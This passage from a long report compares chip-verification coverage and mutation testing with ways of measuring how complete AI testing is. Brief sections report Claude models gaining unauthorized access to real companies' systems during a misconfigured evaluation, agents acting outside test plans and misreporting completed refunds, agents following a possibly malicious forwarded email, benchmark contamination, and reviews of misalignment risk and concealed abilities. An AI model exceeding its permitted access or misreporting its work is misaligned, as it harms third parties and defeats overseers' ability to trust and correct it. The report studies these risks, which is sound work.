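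When Certitude finds a fault that the tests miss, it saves time by setting aside related faults until an engineer has dealt with the first. On one small system-on-chip, it had classified only 2,811 of 44,812 faults after more than seven days, so a score based on such a run could change a lot.

Engineers' time is just as limiting. Brownell found that each missed fault takes an engineer between an hour and a day to resolve. With 10,000 faults, even a team that met the 10% limit could have 990 that fail to propagate, which would take at least 990 hours to resolve. The order in which faults are tested therefore matters. Brownell starts with faults on module inputs and outputs, then moves to reset, control statements and finally single operators. A testbench that doesn't detect a module output stuck at zero is unlikely to detect a subtle change inside the module.

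Some of this work is wasted on equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original. Suppose a mutant changes the condition for the packet FIFO's "full" flag from `level == 16` to `level >= 16`. The level never exceeds 16, so no test can kill that mutant. If 50 of the serial port's 146 surviving mutants were equivalent, its true score would be 1,133/1,229, or 92.2%. A formal tool can remove many equivalent mutants by proving that the mutant and the original always give the same outputs, though it may run out of time on harder designs.

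### Whether inserted faults resemble real ones

Brownell says that inserted faults aren't meant to imitate designers' mistakes. They only change the design's behavior, and a testbench that misses the change may miss a real bug too. This is a good reason to investigate surviving mutants, but a testbench that kills every mutant could still miss a real bug. Replacing a plus with a minus gives wrong results for most operands, whereas random operands would almost never have exposed the Pentium 4's multiplier bug.

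*AssertLLM2* (2026), a benchmark for generated assertions, acknowledges that small code changes mainly represent localized faults. It treats the share of these changes that assertions catch as a lower bound on the assertions' effectiveness. For bugs as rare as Intel's, the share is more likely to overstate their effectiveness than understate it. As an alternative, *GateTruth* cites Mantra, a tool that bases its changes on reported RTL bugs.

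Neither approach deals with code the designer forgot to write, because a tool can alter only existing code. If the packet FIFO had no header check, the tests could kill every mutant without sending a faulty header.

### Bugs that pass OpenTitan's tests

Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, inserted 564 single-line bugs into four OpenTitan blocks from Earl Grey 1.0.0, apparently the version in Chromebooks. Of the altered designs, 241 passed every test in OpenTitan's own testbenches. The researchers then removed duplicates, designs that behaved identically to the original, designs whose changed behavior the tests never triggered, and cases that their tools couldn't decide or handle. In the remaining 68, the bug changed the module's outputs during the tests, but no checker reported an error.

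Some of the checkers would obviously miss certain bugs. One block produces electrical pulses of a set length and period, but its checker silently skips any pulse whose period differs from the expected one, so it misses wrong periods. Another block sends data to other chips, and its checker compares the bytes but not the timing of the signal that selects the receiving chip.

The researchers also tried to find these bugs without knowing where they were. They gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the specification and a recording of the signals from passing tests, but not the RTL. They asked it to find contradictions between the two and write assertions about them. A bug counted as confirmed only if a formal tool showed that an assertion failed on the altered design and held on the original. The model flagged 55 of the 68 bugs, and its assertions confirmed 41. With the specification and signal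 names but no recordings, it confirmed 11.

Of the 167 assertions that reached the formal tool, 86 also failed on the original design, so their failures were not evidence of the inserted bug. A real project has no bug-free original to compare against, so an engineer would have to judge each one. But many of the 86 matched OpenTitan's documentation and failed because the RTL doesn't follow it. According to one block's documentation, disabling a channel resets its outputs, but the RTL keeps the channel active until it has finished its pattern.

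OpenTitan's verification is probably less weak than the 68 bugs suggest. The researchers ran a selection of tests with one random seed each, while OpenTitan's normal regressions use more seeds. Some of the 27 unconfirmed bugs may not violate any stated requirement. The blind spots in the checkers are stronger evidence of weakness, because more seeds wouldn't remove them.

### Does higher coverage predict that tests find more faults?

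In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes studied this question in software, using 31,000 test suites drawn at random from the existing tests of five large Java programs. For each suite, they measured three kinds of code coverage and the share of mutants it killed. They also compared suites with the same number of tests, because larger suites tend to cover more code and kill more mutants even if coverage itself adds nothing.

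*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reports that suite size correlated strongly with the mutation score. With size fixed, coverage correlated only moderately with the raw score, which is the share of all mutants killed, and weakly with the normalized score, which divides the killed mutants by only those in code the suite covered. This difference makes sense because coverage mainly reflects activation. A suite that runs more code can kill more mutants in total, but the normalized score depends on what happens after the code has run.

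The study undermines the practice of treating a coverage percentage as a measure of how well a suite finds faults. It does not show that filling coverage holes is useless. Teams normally raise coverage by adding tests, so holding the number of tests fixed removes much of the benefit. A random selection of old tests also differs from a suite in which engineers wrote tests for particular holes.

Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants in place of real bugs. Papadakis and colleagues later tested that substitution and found that mutation scores also largely stopped correlating with the detection of real bugs once they controlled for test suite size. The evidence is mixed, though, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, cites research in which the two did correlate.

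Zhao and colleagues repeated both studies with 101,123 Java tests written by 11 language models. They used 318 methods that had contained real bugs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relation. For branch coverage and the raw mutation score, they found:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Random groups of suites from all models | 0.38 |
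| Averages for each model | 0.82 |
| Averages for each model, 10 tests per suite | 0.78 |

Coverage was a poor guide to bug detection among suites from a single model, with most correlations below 0.2. It was a better guide when comparing models, presumably because a model that reaches more code also tends to write better checks. But that comparison has only 13 data points, counting two versions each of two models. When the researchers pooled all the branches and mutants instead of averaging over methods, the correlation across models fell from 0.82 to 0.25, which could easily be chance.

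Across random groups, the correlation between branch coverage and detection of real bugs was 0.39 when the models were given a corrected version of the code. When they were given the buggy version, coverage was no longer a reliable indicator of bug detection. Agents that write chip tests from the RTL also work from code that may contain bugs.

None of these studies used RTL, where coverage should predict fault detection better if the testbench has a good shared checker. A software test usually contains its own checks, so a test with weak checks can raise coverage without finding many bugs. In a typical chip testbench, one reference model checks every random test. But if the shared checker can't detect some kinds of bug, as in OpenTitan's pulse block, every test will miss them.

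The software results also provide little evidence about the last few percent of coverage before tapeout, where test suites differ much less than random selections do. They don't address functional coverage, which can point to missing code. The hardware evidence is more limited but consistent with the software results. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model guided only by coverage found few of the inserted bugs.

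### When proof replaces coverage as the stopping rule

A team that relies on formal proof has to ask whether it has proved enough properties, rather than whether it has run enough tests. For exhaustive verification, Blackmore's sign-off rule at Infineon requires every property to pass and the set of properties to be complete.

A team might prove that the packet FIFO never holds more than 16 packets and that packets leave in the order they arrived. A FIFO that refused every packet would satisfy both properties, so the team also needs a property that requires the FIFO to accept a good packet when it has space. In the strictest sense, a property set is complete if any two designs that satisfy it always give the same outputs for the same inputs. Few specifications are precise enough to support such a set, and some deliberately leave a choice to the designer.

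Mutation testing can expose gaps in a property set. Busch's *An Efficient Methodology for Mutation-Coverage-Collection of Formal-Property-Checking* describes how Infineon switches on inserted faults and repeats the proofs. If a property still holds, no permitted input can reveal the fault through that property. This is a stronger result than a fault surviving simulation, where another seed might have caught it. For the packet FIFO, a fault that always refuses packets would not violate the first two properties, which would show that the third was missing. Before switching on any faults, Infineon (2022) repeats the proofs and excludes any property that fails.

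Proof also helps with faults that would take too long to reach in simulation. Busch's example is a 24-bit counter whose top bit has a fault. Simulation from reset would have to count for millions of cycles, but some proof methods don't start from reset and find the fault quickly. Infineon requires the properties to detect every fault in reachable, non-redundant code, and allows exceptions only after an individual risk analysis. Checking a design with tens of thousands of faults and several hundred properties takes from days to a few weeks.

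Machine-written properties are still far from that standard. The assertions that *AssertGen* (2025) generated with language models caught 31% of the inserted faults in a communication block and 15% in an encryption-related one. *AssertGen* skipped the largest module because the run would have taken more than 120 hours. It also argues that assertions usually target certain important properties and don't need a high detection rate. That is reasonable when assertions supplement simulation, but a property set that replaces simulation does need a high detection rate.

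Intel used formal verification on a server processor block that records memory errors. Bugs in the block had repeatedly reached silicon. Gupta and Jain, in *Covering All the bases*, report that two engineers found four new bugs in eight weeks, after simulation had stopped finding any. In one, a write that arrived one cycle after a read error at the same address updated the record for a different address. A couple of the bugs had also been in earlier generations of the block. Gupta and Jain say the work guaranteed "0 bugs left", which is too strong, because their coverage measures could show whether the properties observed the existing logic but not whether the engineers had written down everything the block should do.

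Li and colleagues verified an Intel block using only formal methods. They required coverage of all 18,737 functional cover points as well as proofs, partly because 5% of the assertions were proven only to a limited depth. Trying to prove assertions also forced the designer to clarify or improve 78 of the 104 requirements in the specification. Those changes matter because engineers can't write a complete set of properties from vague or missing requirements.

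Simulation can expose gaps in a formal specification. *Using Formal Specifications to Monitor and Guide Simulation*, by Tasiran, Yu and colleagues, describes such a check for the Alpha 21364, a later processor in the Alpha line. Architects wrote about 2,000 lines of formal rules for keeping the caches of several processors consistent. At each step of a simulation, a tool checked that the rules allowed what the hardware had done. If the hardware reached a state for which the rules allowed no next step, the architects might have overlooked that state when they designed the protocol. The engineers had to write 8,000 lines of code to translate the hardware's signals into the terms of the specification, and a mistake in that code could hide a bug, as a broken checker can.

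## How coverage of AI tests has been measured

AI developers have adapted code coverage by counting the parts of the system that the tests exercised, and functional coverage by counting the situations that the tests produced. The denominator is usually the hardest part to define, because few AI systems have a specification detailed enough to supply a list of bins.

### Code and neurons

A neural network computes its answer by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Training sets the strength of the connections between neurons, so no programmer writes the rules that the network follows. Ordinary code coverage therefore shows very little about how thoroughly the network has been tested. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

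Code coverage is more useful for the software around a model. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as email or a database. An ordinary program, called a harness, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the conditions in harness code that depend on the model's behavior. Existing tests fully covered only 14 of the 98 conditions that control the order of the agent's work and left 62 uncovered. They fully covered 17.7% of the conditions that depend on text the model has generated. The total number of conditions is as well defined as it is for RTL, and the gaps in coverage suggest what to test next. The figures don't show whether closing those gaps would expose more faults.

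To measure the network itself, Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. If N is the set of neurons and T is the set of test inputs, then

coverage = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|.

(The formula printed in the paper asks for every input to activate the neuron, but the algorithm counts a neuron once any input has done so.) Suppose a network has four neurons, and three test inputs produce these outputs:

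| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the tests cover neurons 1 and 2, so coverage is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 adds neuron 4 and raises coverage to 75%, and a threshold of 0 raises it to 100%. All three percentages would be the same if the network had answered every input incorrectly.

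Neuron coverage also counts each neuron separately, like a chip coverage model with coverpoints but no crosses. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars and mistakes a clown for a car because of the red nose. An ordinary face would activate a "nose" neuron and a red car would activate a "red" neuron, so two harmless pictures could cover both neurons without activating them together.

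The DeepXplore program started with an input that several networks classified alike. It altered the input until one network disagreed with the others, while trying to activate a neuron that no earlier test had activated. Its stopping rule was a chosen level of neuron coverage. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One network for a self-driving car steered correctly in one picture but into a guardrail in a slightly darker version.

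Other researchers soon questioned whether coverage was the reason these tests found faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argued that the tests more likely found them by deliberately searching for inputs that make networks fail. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reported that tests could still find unusual behavior after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

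In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more directly by modifying existing methods of attacking networks so that the generated inputs would activate more neurons. As coverage rose, the inputs exposed fewer defects and looked less natural. This is worse than the usual complaint about code coverage, that raising it exposes few additional bugs.

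Later criteria measured more than whether each neuron had activated. One of the best known, NLC, has no threshold and measures how much the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that NLC is unsuitable for deciding when to stop testing, because its score can fall as tests are added. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

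NLC's designers suggested updating the score only when a test raises it, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 run first, and 100 if they run last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team could use it to compare test suites or generate new tests, but not to tell how much testing remained.

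Most early studies looked at networks that process images. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven coverage criteria to language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that the model still got right or 5,000 that it now got wrong. In one example, the model still got the text right when "How" became "Htow", but not when "medicine" became "medicwne". If coverage is sensitive to errors, adding the texts that the model got wrong should raise it much more than adding the ones it got right.

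It hardly did. These are the average increases, in percentage points, for models of BERT's type:

| What the criterion counts | Harmless changes | Changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons above a threshold of 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Sections of each neuron's output range, with 100 sections per neuron | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Neuron outputs outside their usual range | 19.3 | 19.8 |

Across all the criteria and models, texts that caused errors added only about 0.3 points more coverage than harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.25, BERT reached 100% neuron coverage on the original texts alone. BERT had classified all of those texts correctly, so a team that stopped testing at 100% coverage would have found no errors.

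The criteria were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues built test suites by making many slight alterations to a small sample of texts. The criteria ranked these suites below a set of 5,000 different texts, as expected, in about four fifths of comparisons. Kim and colleagues object to this kind of experiment because a more diverse suite doesn't always deserve a higher coverage score. Still, a developer could reasonably use neuron coverage to notice that a large test suite is repetitive. The models tested were small and old by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer ones.

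The denominator in neuron coverage comes from the trained network, and a better formula wouldn't solve the problem this creates. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test suite with high neuron coverage may share the biases of the training data. If a driving network has never learned to recognize a fallen cyclist, it may have no neurons that respond to one, in which case the coverage report will show no hole. Code coverage also shows no hole when a chip designer forgets to write the header check.

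### Driving scenarios

Automated driving has a better source for the denominator. Developers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as road types, speeds and weather. They can then divide this domain into scenarios and bins, much as a chip engineer divides a specification.

Yoav Hollander, who created the e language, applied coverage-driven verification to autonomous driving. In his Foretellix essay on coverage, he treats an autonomous vehicle among other cars and pedestrians as the same kind of problem as a cache shared by several processors.

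Consider a scenario in which another car cuts in ahead on a highway. Its parameters could have these bins:

| Parameter | Bins | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed (km/h) | 60–80, 80–100, 100–120, 120–130 | 4 |
| Gap when the other car cuts in (meters) | Under 10, 10–20, 20–40, over 40 | 4 |
| Other car's relative speed | Slower, equal, faster | 3 |
| Road surface | Dry, wet, snow | 3 |

The cross has 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 bins. If the operational design domain excludes snow, 48 of them drop out, leaving 96. Suppose tests have filled 90 bins, all on dry or wet roads. Coverage is 62.5% with the snow bins counted in the total and 93.75% without them.

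Excluding snow is easier to defend than deleting a difficult bin from a chip's coverage model, because it also restricts how the product can be used. The vehicle must detect snow and not drive itself in it. That behavior needs its own tests, including some in which snow starts halfway through a trip.

One hit per bin is weak evidence here, because a vehicle might brake in time when the gap is 19 meters but not when it is 11, and both gaps belong to the same bin. Hollander describes a bin as an area to "dig around" for bugs and recommends filling it many times with different random values. The essay also includes criticality, a measure of how close a test came to a dangerous state. Criticality has no 100% to reach, but it would identify a test in which the vehicle stopped just short of a collision.

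Hollander also suggests repeating ordinary bins under stress, such as in dense traffic during a snowstorm. Crossing N bins with S stress scenarios and G general modes of operation gives a "super-cross" of N × S × G combinations. For the cut-in scenario's 96 bins, ten kinds of stress and five modes would give 4,800 combinations for this one maneuver. Hollander considers the full set too large and would repeat all the bins only for selected stresses and modes. The essay gives no figures on whether fuller scenario coverage finds more driving faults.

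Regulators have not made a coverage percentage the main test either. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation calls for manufacturers to provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says of a related draft that the approach avoids prescribing a single performance metric. A report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, about a March 2026 session describes the drafts as relying less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service.

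Scenarios still matter as evidence. The proposal for the related technical regulation, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and road tests. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. For automated parking, the European Commission asks for safety validation "through selected scenarios". A manufacturer could include 93.75% coverage of the cut-in scenario in its safety case, but it would also have to justify its choice of parameters, bin sizes and simulator. This resembles Infineon's split between objectives and targets.

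### Benchmarks for language models

People can ask a general-purpose language model for almost anything, so it has no operational design domain to divide into bins. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) instead defines its own grid, called HELM, with 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy, robustness, fairness and toxicity. Each scenario combines a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about books in English.

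HELM reports that before the project, developers and researchers had tested 30 prominent models on an average of 17.9% of its 16 core scenarios, or about three per model. HELM raised the average to 96.0% and missed the rest because of technical problems. It also took 98 of the 112 possible measurements (7 kinds for each of the 16 scenarios), or 87.5%.

Both denominators are explicit, but the researchers chose them. The 96.0% shows that HELM tested almost all the models on the same scenarios. It doesn't show that the scenarios represent 96.0% of what people do with a model, and Liang and colleagues say covering every scenario is impossible. They list major omissions, such as neglected dialects of English and measures of trustworthiness. Like a coverage hole report, the list identifies what wasn't tested, but it can include only gaps that somebody has noticed.

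Some of the cells that HELM newly filled revealed weaknesses, although it wasn't designed to show whether higher coverage finds more faults. One large model, TNLG v2, ranked third on questions about stories, answering 72.6% correctly. When the researchers made small changes such as typos, its accuracy fell to 38.9%. A benchmark that measured only ordinary accuracy would have missed this drop.

A filled cell can still be misleading. Liang and colleagues found that presenting the examples in a prompt differently could raise a model's accuracy on the same scenario from 30% to 80%. The cell counts as covered either way. Test questions can also leak into training data. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) built "cheating" models by training them on the test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM. A model can gain points this way without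 getting better at the task, while the benchmark's coverage stays at ten out of ten. Chip coverage models don't have to account for this because RTL isn't trained.

### Tests for AI agents

Agents are harder to cover because each run can involve many steps. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, report that no widely accepted standard exists for deciding whether agent tests are adequate. Developers rely on project-specific choices, such as grouping similar requests, sampling past runs or setting an acceptable failure rate. Huo and colleagues propose counting patterns of tool use, states of the agent's memory and effects on outside systems. They also warn that one run per scenario may not be enough, because an agent can respond differently to the same request.

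Some recent proposals state a denominator for coverage. *AgentAssay* (2026) combines five kinds of coverage, including coverage of tools and of the language models an agent is meant to work with. Model coverage is the number of models tested divided by the number intended, so an agent tested with one of four intended models has 25% model coverage.

*AgentAssay* combines the five scores with a geometric mean, the fifth root of their product. If one score is 25% and the other four are 100%, the total is 0.25^(1/5), or 76%, compared with 85% for an ordinary average. If any score is zero, the total is zero, so a team can't hide a completely untested area behind good scores elsewhere, as it could with an ordinary average. But each score's denominator still comes from a list that the developers wrote.

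*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) is closer to functional coverage, since it counts the requirements written in a prompt. It first measures how surprising a test is to a language model that has read the prompt. It then emphasizes one requirement and measures the surprise again. The requirement counts as covered if

H(test | prompt with the requirement emphasized) − H(test | prompt) < τ,

where H is the measure of surprise and τ is a threshold of zero or below. Suppose a prompt forbids refunds after 30 days. If emphasizing this rule lowers the surprise of a test from 2.1 to 1.8, the difference is −0.3, so the test covers the rule at a threshold of −0.1. This suggests that the test concerns the rule, but the test may still lack a check that would fail if the agent paid a late refund. A requirement missing from the prompt also has no bin.

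Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to measure what existing safety benchmarks leave out in *Who Tests the Testers?*. Their tool, SafeAudit, works on one environment at a time, such as an email system and its tools. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that could end badly and turns them into 500 test cases, with ordinary users rather than attackers. SafeAudit also converts the existing benchmark into short safety rules, each strict enough to prevent one of the benchmark's known failures, and gives the agent these rules one after another. The benchmark's "uncovered rate" is the share of the 500 cases that still end unsafely.

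Chen and colleagues applied this to three benchmarks and 12 environments and conclude that the benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. The rates varied widely, from 5.6% to 78.0% in their main experiment. Part of the variation comes from the agent, as these results for a single benchmark show:

| Model in the agent | Email | Health | Travel | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
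| GPT-4o-mini | 56.4% | 69.6% | 51.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.0% | 39.8% | 46.4% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 13.4% | 8.0% | 7.6% |

Every row uses the same benchmark. GPT-5 probably does better because it can apply a rule to cases the rule doesn't mention, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The uncovered rate therefore depends on both the benchmark and the agent, and a team can't read it as the share of all dangers that the benchmark misses. The low rates are also less certain, because the model that judged whether each run was safe is 91.5% accurate. Its mistakes could account for much of a rate near 8%.

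The denominator of the uncovered rate is the set of cases that SafeAudit generated. Chen and colleagues call the full space of unsafe interactions unbounded and don't claim to measure all of it. They plot the uncovered rate as they add test cases. The rate rises and then levels off, which may only mean that the generator has stopped producing new kinds of cases.

### A grid for a customer-service agent

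A company that deploys an agent for one purpose can build a much more complete grid than HELM's. Suppose an online shop's agent has these four axes:

| Axis | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Refund, exchange, late delivery, address change, cancellation, billing error, product question, account closure | 8 |
| Tool | Order search, parcel tracker, payments, email, account editor | 5 |
| Permission | Guest, customer, employee, supervisor | 4 |
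| Language | English, Spanish, French | 3 |

The full cross has 8 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 480 cells. The team first looks for impossible ones. If the payment system rejects every call made on behalf of a guest, the 8 × 3 = 24 cells that combine guests with payments can't occur, and 456 remain. The team should exclude those 24 cells only if separate software enforces the rule. If the rule is just an instruction to the model, the agent might break it, so these cells need tests more than most.

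The team also has to define when a cell counts as hit. It should count only when the agent calls the tool, not whenever the tool is available, for the same reason that the packet FIFO's testbench samples when a packet arrives. A checker should compare the shop's records with the expected result after each run, because an agent can tell a customer "Your refund is on its way" without having issued the refund.

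Testers can set the request, the permission and the language, but the agent chooses the tool. Some cells may therefore stay empty however many requests the team sends. Suppose the first regression fills 400 of the 456 cells, or 87.7%, and the team investigates the other 56:

- In 32 cells, the agent should have sent an email in French. The French test accounts had no email addresses, so one correction to the test data fills them all.
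- In 18 cells, the random requests never gave the agent a reason to use the tool. The team writes directed tests for these.
- In six cells, an employee or supervisor closes an account and the agent uses the parcel tracker, in any of the three languages. The agent has no need to track a parcel here, so the team waives the cells and records the risk that it might do so anyway.

The tests now fill 450 cells and the team has waived six, so the grid is closed. But one passing run per cell is weak evidence of reliability when an agent's behavior varies between runs. By the same arithmetic as for soak tests, the team needs 59 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a cell's failure rate is below 5%, or 26,550 runs for all 450 cells. A 1% limit requires 299 runs per cell, or 134,550 in total. This is feasible if software checks the results, but not if people have to read every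 conversation.

The grid would still miss a failure that Chen and colleagues found. A user asked an agent to reply to an invoice with the payment link from the same email. The agent replied in the right conversation but took the link from a different, forwarded email that may have been malicious. At the online shop, the same mistake could occur when a customer reports a billing error in English and the agent answers by email. The tests have filled that cell, perhaps 299 times, but always with only one relevant email in the mailbox. A checker that looks for a reply to the right customer with a working payment link would also pass the faulty run.

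The grid has no axis for where the agent got its information. The team could add one with four values (the current message, a forwarded message, the shop's records and an outside website), which would turn the original 480 cells into 1,920. Tests covering this axis would have caught the mistake, but the team had no obvious reason to add it before seeing the failure. Other equally reasonable additions wouldn't help. For example, replacing the single tool with every sequence of three tool calls would give 8 × 5³ × 4 × 3 = 12,000 cells, and the tests could fill all of them without putting a second payment link in the mailbox.

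## Whether an evaluation suite can say when AI testing is complete

The online shop's team could close its grid because it had written the grid, for one product with five tools. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such grid but still has to decide when to release the model. Leading developers currently compare test results with thresholds, write an argument about the remaining risk, and ask outsiders to review that argument.

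### How developers decide now

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after internal tests placed the model above a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The next issue (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed a model release, citing a safety review.

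But a threshold only determines what the developer does with a result, not how much testing is enough to conclude that a model is below it. That conclusion is hard to support because, although one successful attack proves that a model can attack, a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or instructions.

The independent evaluator METR (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR gave it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because that would have taken more hard tasks than METR had ready. METR relied instead on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

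A chip team wants its design to pass every test, but when an AI model passes every task in a capability test, evaluators learn only that the tasks were too easy to measure its limit. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached this point.

Anthropic publishes its reasoning periodically. Its *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its main argument about misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers didn't intend). The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and the seventh is that the threat modeling is sufficient. The seventh is the closest equivalent to coverage closure because it means that the list of dangers is long enough, but nobody can check it by counting bins.

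The calendar also has a large influence on when testing stops. The policy behind these reports calls for one every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also used a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, for a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. A fixed period makes reports easier to compare, but it ends on schedule even if the tests are still finding new problems.

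OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains what three kinds of evidence can reveal and where each falls short: fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits.

No AI developer appears to have published a completion criterion like OpenTitan's V3, which combines a list of what to test with a rule for declaring the list finished. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly that companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

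### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined for METR Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

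METR nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

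METR's two conclusions are compatible, but together they are a poor basis for a stopping rule. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, that conclusion stops being valid as the models improve. A stopping rule needs tests that would have given different results if the model had been dangerous. Mutation testing checks a chip testbench for this kind of sensitivity, which METR found lacking here.

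A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was similarly mixed. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought these models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had extensive non-public data, so ignorance can't explain the disagreement. A bin in a coverage model is either hit or not, whereas deciding whether a model has crossed this threshold requires interpretation.

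Readers can't easily settle the disagreement for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means the public can't check METR's conclusions.

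### A specification and a finite list

Coverage closure depends on a written specification. AI developers have similar documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe in prose how a model should behave, but these are harder to turn into tests. A chip engineer can write "the packet FIFO never holds more than 16 packets" as a one-line assertion, but not "don't give dangerous help", because the right answer to a question about a toxin may depend on who is asking and why.

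Chip specifications can be vague too, as Intel's engineers found when they tried to prove a block correct. But the designer could clarify the requirements, because someone had the authority to decide what the block should do. For a general-purpose model, reasonable people disagree about many of the unclear cases, and a longer specification wouldn't settle them.

Writing a finite list of tests for a model is much easier than getting others to agree that the list is long enough. In August 2026, METR reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents had acted during a test in ways that no test plan had listed. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) later discussed the incident.

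Coverage models for chips can also be incomplete, but Intel's Banias team could name the functions it had left out of its model because they were in the design. An agent with a web browser can attempt almost anything a person can do online, so its developer has no comparable list to work through.

### Control over the inputs

Chip engineers control every input to the design they are testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how an AI test can lack this control. Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems four times during testing. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the evaluation partner's misconfigured setup was connected to the open internet.

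Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

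The wider search suggests that such incidents were uncommon. But a coverage report would have counted the four runs as ordinary simulated attacks, and one of them went unnoticed for about seven months. The final result also depends on how reliably Claude detects misbehavior by other Claude models, so the search needs its own test with planted incidents.

### A trustworthy checker

Checkers should be most reliable in programming, where software can test an answer automatically. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. A model receives the existing code and a description of a problem, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

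In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

| Flaw | Problems | Share of those audited |
|---|---|---|
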